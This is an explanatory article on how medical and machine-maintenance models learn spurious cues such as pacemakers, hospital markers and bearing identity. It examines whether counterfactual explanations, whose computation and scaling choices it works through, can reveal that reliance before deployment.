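# Counterfactual explanations as a test for spurious correlations in healthcare and maintenance models

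## What spurious correlations and counterfactual explanations are

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between some property of the data and an outcome that holds in the data used to build a model but not where people will use it. A model that depends on such a link can look accurate in testing and then fail in a hospital or factory. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, usually as close to the original as possible, that receives a different prediction from the model. Researchers have proposed using these explanations to check, before a model goes into use, whether its predictions depend on spurious correlations.

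*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier trained to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays in which every patient with the condition also had a pacemaker. On new images with the same pairing, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98, where 1 means ranking every patient with the condition above every patient without it and 0.5 is random guessing. Its AUROC fell to 0.58 on images where pacemakers were equally common in both groups, because it had mostly learned to detect pacemakers.

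The maintenance case concerns rolling bearings, which let a motor shaft turn with little friction. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to tell from vibration signals which part of a bearing had a fault. The networks scored a perfect 1.00 on the bearings used in training, tested under a different motor load, but about 0.63 on bearings that were not in the training data. They had learned to recognise individual bearings and the fault label that went with each.

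Weng and colleagues deliberately paired pacemakers with disease to create a model with a known defect. Similar behaviour also appears in models that nobody set up this way. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model that handles both images and text had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and one of the main concepts behind its answers was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found signs that MedCLIP, another image-and-text model, picks up on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

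### Models, data and distribution shift

A predictive model is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as an image or a second of vibration, and returns a prediction of an outcome *y*, such as a diagnosis or a fault type. Developers fit it to a training set, a collection of *N* examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) with known outcomes. They adjust the model's parameters θ to make the average error on those examples as small as possible:

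(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *L* penalizes the gap between prediction and truth. Any property of the input that lowers this average is a cue that the model can learn to use, whether it is the outline of the heart or the metal box beside it.

Developers then measure performance on a test set, examples that played no part in the fitting. The score fairly predicts performance on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution, meaning that inputs and outcomes occur together with the same probabilities *P*(*x*, *y*). In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) observe that this assumption often fails when a model is used outside the laboratory, because scanners, patient populations and disease rates differ from place to place. Such a difference is called distribution shift. Data leakage is another problem, where information in the data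 makes test results better than performance in real use, for example when the same bearing appears in both the training set and the test set.

### When a correlation is spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable. Some spurious correlations are still dependable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so the brightness of the night predicts the tide reasonably well, though it doesn't affect the sea. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used the causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, carried over to new data, matched what a human would use, or did harm when used.

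The definition at the start depends on whether a correlation carries over to where the model will be used, because that matters most to a hospital or plant deciding whether to install the model. The main alternative is based on relevance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) counts a correlation as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended way of solving the task, even when the correlation holds everywhere. Pacemakers go with heart disease in every hospital, which seems to favour this alternative. But the correlation does not hold among patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnostic model is most useful, because they have no pacemakers. A correlation is therefore spurious relative to a particular group of patients or machines, and a developer who has not specified the group cannot say whether a given cue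 is safe.

A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on. A model trained on data full of spurious correlations can still make little use of them, so finding a correlation in the data does not show that the model relies on it.

A confounder is a common cause of a cue and the outcome, which makes the two vary together. Castro and colleagues give the example of sunlight, which raises vitamin D levels and damages skin cells. Vitamin D therefore predicts skin damage, although taking supplements would not affect the skin. Not every shortcut involves a confounder. For example, doctors insert a chest drain because the lung has collapsed, so the cue is a consequence of the outcome. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut cue itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.

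The literature also calls this failure the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst established that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. When Hans could not see the questioner's face, he stopped giving the right answers. Many tests that use counterfactuals follow the same basic idea of removing a suspected cue and observing what happens to the answers.

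### Diagnostic signs are effects

In diagnosis, the disease or fault causes the signs that a model detects. A collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a dark rim of air around the lung, and a cracked bearing can produce a rhythmic knock in a vibration signal. Papers on shortcuts commonly say that a model should rely on "causal relationships" or "causal features", but these signs are effects. A model that used only the causes of disease would have to ignore most of what an X-ray shows.

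Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, drew the distinction between causal prediction, which goes from cause to effect, and anticausal prediction, which goes from effect to cause. Many ordinary classifiers are anticausal, as *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The tremor that an accelerometer records in Parkinson's disease is a symptom, an effect of the disease, and *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) treats the pixel patterns in a brain scan as symptoms in the same sense. *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (2026) lists both diagnosis and fault localisation in machines as anticausal problems.

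There are exceptions, which Castro and colleagues identify by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Retouching a photograph of a skin lesion wouldn't change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. But it could change the label if a dermatologist judges the lesion "benign" or "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, so in that case the image is a cause of the label. Labels taken from radiology reports can fall between the two, since the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image. There are also exceptions in manufacturing. Steinmann and colleagues mention models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal parts from production speed when they should have used the forces applied to the metal, which help to cause the quality.

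A diagnostic model needs cues that stay linked to the condition when the model is in use, and being an effect of the condition does not guarantee this. A chest drain and air between the lung and the chest wall are both effects of a collapsed lung. The air comes with the condition itself, but the drain appears only after a doctor has found the condition and acted on it.

A correlation can persist even when the predicted probability changes. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If half of those examined have the disease, someone with the sign has an 89% chance of being ill. If only 5% have it, the chance drops to about 30%. The disease rate, *P*(*y*), has changed, but the sign is still as common as before in people with the disease and in people without it, so *P*(*x* | *y*) is the same. A developer can correct for this by adjusting the predicted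 probabilities. With a hospital's marker or a bearing's individual vibration pattern, *P*(*x* | *y*) itself changes from one site or machine to the next, and knowing the new rate of disease or faults doesn't help.

### What a counterfactual explanation changes

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which focuses on people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation has the general form "the model gave score *p* because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had taken other values and all the others had stayed the same, it would have given score *p*′". An ideal explanation changes the values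 as little as possible.

Feature attribution, another common type of explanation, scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a specific alternative input and the different prediction the model makes for it.

Wachter and colleagues stress that statements of this kind describe only what the decision-maker believes, which may not match reality. If someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, it is true that they would have trusted that person less under another star sign, even though the belief is silly. Counterfactuals are therefore attractive for finding shortcuts, because they can accurately describe a model even where the model is wrong about the world, but this also limits what anyone can conclude from them.

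*Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) explains prediction from effect to cause with the example of rain and a wet street, which also illustrates this limit. Suppose a model infers rain from the wetness of the street and the number of open umbrellas. Someone changes the street reading to "dry" and leaves the umbrella count alone, and the prediction flips to "no rain". This is an input change, which alters one part of the model's input and keeps the rest fixed. It shows that the model depends on the street reading, not anything about the weather. A change in the world would be the rain stopping. The street would then dry and the umbrellas would close, because changing a real cause also changes its effects, including those recorded in other measurements.

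Erasing a pacemaker from an X-ray image changes the classifier's input, and is the right way to test whether the classifier relies on the pacemaker. It does not show what the X-ray would have looked like if the patient had never needed a pacemaker, because the patient might then also have had a smaller heart.

### The claim and the standard for judging it

*ConceptCF*, a July 2026 paper by Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, presents a method for generating counterfactuals from sensor signals. Its abstract describes explainability in healthcare and predictive maintenance (forecasting machine failures so that repairs come in time) as "key to ensure these models rely on causal relationships rather than spurious correlations". For diagnosis, "causal relationships" has to mean links that still hold when the model is in use. "Ensure" is a strong word, because an explanation doesn't change the model and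 can at most give someone good grounds to approve, reject or retrain it.

Whether counterfactuals provide such grounds is an empirical question. A successful test would have to flag models that have learned a shortcut and clear those that have not, since a test that flags every model gives no reason to prefer one to another. It would also have to do this before deployment, when the developer may not yet have data from the new hospital or the new machines.

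Checking the first two conditions requires models for which the right answer is known. Experimenters get them by training one model on data with a planted cue, a spurious cue added on purpose, and comparing it with a model trained without that cue. The pacemaker study followed this pattern. Digitally removing the pacemaker lowered the biased classifier's confidence in the disease by 0.40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed the average for a classifier trained on balanced data. Weng and colleagues knew which cue to remove, but a developer with a new model often does not, and a model can pass a test of the wrong cue while relying on a shortcut somewhere else. This is the more dangerous error, because the model then goes into use with its shortcut undetected.

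## How models come to depend on spurious cues and why test scores hide it

Training favors any cue that lowers the average error, whether the disease or fault causes that cue or merely occurs alongside it. An ordinary test set comes from the same hospitals or machines as the training data, so a cue that helped in training usually helps in testing too.

### Why training favours an easy cue

Suppose half of the patients at hospital A have a certain disease. A marker appears on the X-rays of 95% of the patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, so it matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. A real sign of the disease in the lungs matches in 85% of cases. At hospital B, the lung sign still matches in 85% of cases, but the marker matches in only 50%.

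A rule that uses only the marker is 95% accurate on new patients from hospital A but 50% accurate at hospital B, no better than chance. A rule that uses only the lung sign is 85% accurate at both. A developer with test data only from hospital A would choose the marker rule.

Giving the model both cues does not help in this example. Assume that the marker and the lung sign make their mistakes independently. Under the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, the model with the lowest average error weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

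marker: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

lung sign: ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

When the cues disagree, the model always follows the marker because the marker has the larger weight. The model has learned the lung sign, but the sign affects only its confidence, never its yes-or-no answer. Accuracy is therefore still 95% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, the same as for a model that ignores the lung sign.

A model also learns to use the marker sooner than the lung sign. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. A simple model multiplies each cue, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight and adds the results. If all weights start at zero, the first adjustment to a cue's weight is proportional to 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the fraction of cases in which the cue matches the label. This value is 0.90 for the marker and 0.70 for the lung sign.

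A model also learns a cue faster when the cue's values are larger. Doubling the values doubles the adjustment to the cue's weight, and the model multiplies that weight by the doubled values, so the cue's influence on the prediction grows four times as fast. An X-ray marker is a bright letter that looks much the same each time, while pneumonia is often a faint haze that varies from patient to patient. Adjustments shrink as the errors shrink, so once a model has learned a strong cue, less error is left to drive the learning of a weak one.

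Spurious cues get into medical and industrial data in four main ways. A common cause, such as the hospital or the severity of illness, can make the cue and the outcome vary together. Treatment can leave traces in the data or change the outcome. Developers can select patients or machines in a way that ties a cue to the outcome. Data can also leak between the training and test sets. A single dataset can have several of these problems.

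### Confounding by hospital and severity

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Radiology reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also applied the pneumonia label more liberally. The hospital was therefore a confounder, since it affected both how an image looked and how likely it was to be labelled "pneumonia".

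A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher than either because most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without came from different hospitals, and recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

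Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It made heavy use of the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average nearly three-quarters of the regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

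Zech and colleagues then tested whether the network relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The second network looked far better on the usual test, which uses new images from the same hospitals. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the difference between 0.732 and 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large for chance to explain.

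Restricting a model to one hospital doesn't remove this kind of confounding. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

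### Traces of treatment

An older project on pneumonia shows how medical care can make a dangerous condition look protective. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. The team trained a neural network and a model made of readable rules, and the neural network was more accurate on the test set. One of the rules, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data.

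Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and that doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. That treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

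No test on past patients would have exposed the error, because the pattern held for all of them. Data from a second hospital would not have helped either if its doctors treated asthma the same way. The correlation would have broken down only when the model began to influence treatment. The team rejected the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. They went ahead only with models people could understand, such as logistic regression, even though these were less accurate.

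Chest drains can cause a similar failure. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that detects drains could perform well at many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

### How developers put a dataset together

In early 2020 few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so developers commonly took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach. The positive images were 408 X-rays that an online repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, matched the diagnosis perfectly.

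DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset in which the positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain. They report AUROCs of about 0.99 when they tested each network on new images from its own dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Taking positives and negatives from one region had not solved the problem, perhaps because the images still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

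A model can also do badly at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and the researchers checked some of these. Simpler models showed the same drop in performance, so network size did not explain it. Many of the published images showed obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive might have had normal-looking X-rays. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image also changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is direct evidence that the networks used the markers.

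Even the scores of 0.70 to 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts. The position of the patient's shoulders differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use this cue in either one. An external test can detect only the shortcuts that stop working at the new site.

Later work suggests that careful data collection can avoid at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four COVID-19 datasets with networks designed to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain cues that the networks were not designed to detect.

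Similar problems may affect models that diagnose illness from recorded speech. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five widely used clinical speech datasets, using whole recordings, the first second only, or the silent parts joined together. They also cite an earlier finding that silence alone was enough to detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy in another dataset, the Pitt corpus.

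The results varied between datasets. The researchers measured performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are right. A perfect model scores 1. Using features from a speech network called wav2vec 2.0, a classifier for dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings. For one Parkinson's dataset the scores were 0.65 on silence and 0.75 on full recordings, and for another they were 0.46 and 0.74. In that last dataset, most of the useful information seems to have been in the speech.

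Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The dysarthria dataset has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. Silence can also contain breathing, which dysarthria affects. The depression classifier scored 0.74 on both silence and full recordings, but a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, because about three-quarters of the participants were not depressed.

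Jouaiti and Ma's clearest result comes from a dataset of people who stutter, for which they predicted the place of recording instead of a diagnosis. They achieved a score of 0.89 using silence alone. Recordings can therefore carry a strong cue to where they were made. Whether a diagnostic model uses this cue depends on whether patients and healthy volunteers were recorded in different places. Jouaiti and Ma did not identify the exact cues behind their other results.

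### Data leakage in bearing tests

Maintenance researchers often work with a few bearings and a large number of recordings. They cut each recording into short segments and divide the data between training and testing. Vieira and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this:

- A segment-wise split puts different segments of the same recording into the training and test sets.
- A condition-wise split tests the model under a different load, speed or other condition, but on the same bearings.
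- A bearing-wise split puts all the data from any one bearing into either the training set or the test set.

Only the bearing-wise split measures whether the model can detect faults in a bearing that was not in its training data, which is what plant operators usually need to know. With the other two splits, a model can also raise its score by recognising individual bearings.

Earlier studies had found that accuracy dropped sharply with bearing-wise splits. But setting some bearings aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which could itself have lowered accuracy. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data. The table shows their results for a neural network that received the frequency content of the vibration signals, given as AUROCs averaged over the types of fault.

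| Dataset | Segment-wise | Condition-wise | Bearing-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve University | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Paderborn University | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| University of Ottawa | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The same network, with the same training, can score perfectly or only slightly better than chance depending on which bearings are in the test set, so weaker training cannot explain the lower scores.

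The condition-wise split made less difference on the Ottawa data, probably for two reasons. Each bearing in that dataset was recorded first in good condition and then with a fault, so a model can't tell whether a bearing is faulty just by recognising it. The researchers also replaced only the test set's recordings of severe faults with data from bearings the model had seen in training.

Using the Case Western data, researchers examined the features that most influenced one network's predictions. These features had similar values for the same bearing, even under different loads, but often had quite different values for other bearings with the same fault. One would expect this pattern if the network had memorised individual bearings.

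More data helps only if it includes more bearings. In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues held the number of training samples constant and varied how many bearings they came from. Scores rose with the number of bearings on all three datasets. Recording the same few bearings for longer would enlarge the dataset but leave the same weakness. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts in medical images.

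The team examined 18 papers on bearing diagnosis published in 2025 to find out how common the problem still was. They drew ten at random from suitable papers in one leading journal and added eight from elsewhere. Eight papers used a random split, nine used a condition-wise split and one did not explain its splitting method. None reported a bearing-wise split. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%.

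The sample is small, and estimates of how many papers are affected differ. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews as finding problems in over 90% of papers. One of those reviews, *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, gives a more cautious estimate in its abstract. Of 55 papers that used the Paderborn data, it classifies ten as likely to be affected and six as having dealt with the problem properly, which leaves 39 in neither group. In its own experiments, accuracy fell by more than 40% depending on how the researchers split the data, which supports the main point.

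A few papers, however, appear to have used strict bearing-wise splits on the Paderborn data and still reported strong results, including 98.3% accuracy in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

A "leakage-safe" split can still put data from the same bearing in both the training and test sets. Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, require the two sets to come from different recordings. This keeps segments of one recording from appearing in both sets, but two recordings can come from the same bearing. If the model is meant for new machines, even splitting by bearing can be too lenient, and the developer should hold back whole machines for testing. Splitting by bearing also wouldn't reveal that a model relies on interference found only in recordings of faulty bearings,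 because that interference would be in both the training and test sets.

### A simulation with a known limit

Nobody knows how accurately a model could classify real bearings using only signs of faults, so a score of 100% does not prove that a model relies on spurious cues. Vieira and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which they could calculate the limit. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. Each sample consists of 51 numbers. Three are fault features, which average 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing, with a base value of 8 and no general information about faults. Every number also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

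The best way to use the three fault features is to average them and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75, halfway between the two groups. Averaging three numbers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The threshold is therefore 0.75/0.58 ≈ 1.30 standard deviations from the mean of each group. The chance that a sample falls on the correct side is

Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 0.903

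where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. On bearings it has not encountered, no model can be expected to do better than 90.30%.

The researchers trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features, and a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Both scored above 90.30% on new samples from the training bearings, which was possible only by using the identity features. This leaked test also favoured logistic regression, even though the decision tree did better on new bearings when the training set had at least four bearings.

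Training on more bearings improved the results on new bearings and reduced the effect of leakage, probably because each identity feature helps with only one bearing, while a fault feature helps with every faulty one. Identity features therefore become less useful as the number of bearings grows. If logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and trains on *B* bearings, half of them faulty, then after the first step of gradient descent the identity features separate faulty from healthy bearings by an amount proportional to 64/*B*. The three fault features together separate them by about 1.69 on the same scale. With four bearings, the identity features contribute more than nine times as much as the fault features. With 40, the two contributions are about equal.

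### Models trained without labels

Factories often have many examples of normal operation and few of faults, so they may use an anomaly detector, which learns only from normal examples and flags anything that looks too different. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that such a model can depend on the wrong parts of the data, even though its training involves no labels that could link a spurious cue to the outcome.

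One of their detectors inspected photographs of products such as bottles and pills. It compared each photograph with the normal ones, pixel by pixel, and scored it based on the squared differences from the closest matches. The detector had an F1 score of 0.92 and missed 4% of the defects. The researchers then shrank the photographs with different software that produces smoother images. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of the defects, even though the images were of better quality.

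Part of each anomaly score had come from fine, irrelevant detail in the background. The new software smoothed this detail away, so every product's score fell, and many defective products no longer reached the threshold. The original test had not revealed the problem because its photographs had been processed with the same software as the training photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the design of the detector, which counts differences in every pixel whether or not they matter. The F1 score of a more sophisticated detector, PatchCore, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. These experiments used photographs, so they don't establish how often detectors that monitor vibration fail in this way.

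The same study found a shortcut in PubMedCLIP, a model that learned to represent medical images by matching them with their captions. The model treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP wrongly flagged 14% of the 70 COVID-free images in its test set as having COVID-19. It classified all 45 images from the NIH correctly, but wrongly flagged 40% of the other 25, which came from the same online repository as the COVID-19 images.

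## How a counterfactual explanation is computed and what it leaves out

To compute a counterfactual explanation, a developer keeps the trained model's parameters fixed and uses an algorithm to search for the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. What counts as small depends on a measure of distance that someone has to choose, and that choice can affect whether the explanation includes a shortcut.

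### The search for the closest change

Wachter and colleagues find the counterfactual *x*′ for an input *x* by solving

min over *x*′, max over λ:  λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's prediction for the changed input, and *y*′ is the prediction the developer wants, such as a disease risk of 0.5. The squared term is zero when the two are equal. The distance *d* grows as *x*′ moves away from *x*, and λ sets how much weight the squared term gets relative to the distance.

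The search starts from random values for *x*′ and repeatedly adjusts each one to lower the total, using the same kind of gradient method that trains neural networks. If the prediction is still too far from *y*′ when the values settle, the algorithm raises λ and searches again. With a complicated model, the search can settle on a change that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) still gives a prediction term plus a distance term as the basic formulation.

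Features come in different units, and a year of age is not comparable with a unit of blood glucose. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's typical spread and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median distance of its values from their median. For the values 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20, the median is 4, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 16, and the MAD is 2. The extreme value of 20 has no special influence. Under this measure, a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies widely than in one that hardly varies.

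Wachter and colleagues compared several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the admission test. For a student with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, they searched for changes that would bring the predicted grade down to the average. With squared changes and no scaling, the search cut the GPA to 1.5 and barely changed the LSAT score, because GPAs span a much smaller range of numbers. With the MAD distance on the same network, it lowered the LSAT score to 34 and left the GPA unchanged.

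### An explanation that omits the marker

Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays uses two scores, one for how opaque the lungs look and one for how strongly a hospital's marker shows in the image. Its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of disease, are a constant plus

1.0 × opacity + 0.9 × marker

For one patient the log-odds are 1.8, which means an 86% chance of disease. They must fall by 1.8 for the chance to reach 50%, where the diagnosis flips. The developer can do this by lowering the opacity score by 1.8 or the marker score by 1.8/0.9 = 2.0. To compare the two changes, the developer divides the size of each by the feature's spread.

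| Spread of opacity | Spread of marker | Cost of changing opacity | Cost of changing marker | Feature in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 2.00 | Opacity only |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.80 | 1.67 | Marker only |

With equal spreads, the explanation is that the patient would have been classified as healthy with clearer lungs. This seems medically sound, but it omits a marker that carries almost half of the total weight. When the marker's spread rises to 1.2, the explanation for the same model changes only the marker. Changing both features does not shorten the distance. With equal spreads, lowering opacity by 0.9 and the marker by 1.0 gives a distance of 1.9.

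The same reasoning gives a rule for every linear model. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of feature *k*, *s*ₖ its spread and δₖ the change to it. The log-odds move by Σ *w*ₖδₖ, at a cost of Σ |δₖ|/*s*ₖ. Each unit of cost spent on feature *k* moves the log-odds by |*w*ₖ|*s*ₖ, so

|Σ *w*ₖδₖ| ≤ maxₖ(|*w*ₖ|*s*ₖ) × Σ |δₖ|/*s*ₖ

The two sides are equal when the whole change goes to the feature with the largest product of weight and spread, which gives the closest counterfactual. Unless two features tie for the largest product, every other feature keeps its original value, even if its product is nearly as large. In the example, the products are 1.0 for opacity and 0.9 for the marker, so the explanation changes only opacity. It would change only the marker instead if the marker's spread rose above about 1.11.

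The rule assumes that features can change without limit. If this patient's opacity score is only 1.0 above the lowest possible value, clearing the lungs completely supplies 1.0 of the required 1.8, and the marker has to supply the other 0.8, so the explanation contains both changes. For a neural network, the rule holds approximately for small changes if the local slope of the log-odds replaces the weight.

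Squaring the changes would also have included the marker in the explanation. With equal spreads, the counterfactual would then lower opacity by about 0.99 and the marker by about 0.90. But a squared distance tends to alter every feature a little, and few people could make sense of several hundred small changes. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it leaves most features unchanged and so is easier to communicate. That is a good reason to use it for loan applicants, but a poor one when looking for shortcuts, because the unsquared version can leave them out.

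The spreads are calculated from a dataset, usually the training data, and don't reflect how the model works. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this scaling "somewhat arbitrary". In their example, a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled with one lender's data and $10,000 with a competitor's, so the two lenders may explain similar decisions differently. Similarly, if a hospital recalculated the spreads on images from more sites, the explanation could change even though the classifier had not.

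Cues that are either present or absent cause a further problem, because the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the examples share one value, and the formula then divides by zero. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, uses a scaled standard deviation for such features instead. For a cue that appears in a fraction *p* of the examples, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 for a cue in half of the images and 0.24 for a cue in 6% of them. Adding or removing the rarer cue therefore counts as about twice as large a change, so a search for the smallest change tends to leave it unchanged.

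### What sparsity and plausibility do to the result

A sparse counterfactual changes few features. The unsquared distance already favours sparsity, and some methods add a separate step to increase it. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a widely used program with such a step. After finding a counterfactual, DiCE resets slightly changed features to their original values for as long as the prediction stays flipped. If a search had lowered opacity by 1.8 and the marker by 0.1, this step could reset the marker and remove the only sign that the model uses it.

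A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data, and the simplest way to encourage this is to limit each feature to a sensible range. In the law school example, a counterfactual computed with the unscaled distance raised one student's GPA from 2.7 to 8.4. For a model of diabetes risk with eight inputs, Wachter and colleagues limited every input to the range seen in the training data. The resulting counterfactuals were short and believable, such as one that changed only a woman's insulin level.

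A search can still produce an unlikely combination of values when each value is within its allowed range. Stricter methods penalize unlikely combinations or, for images, make the change with an editor such as a diffusion model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) found from interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that plausible counterfactuals were hard to produce in practice. Many existing techniques used crude approximations or returned the closest training example with a different prediction.

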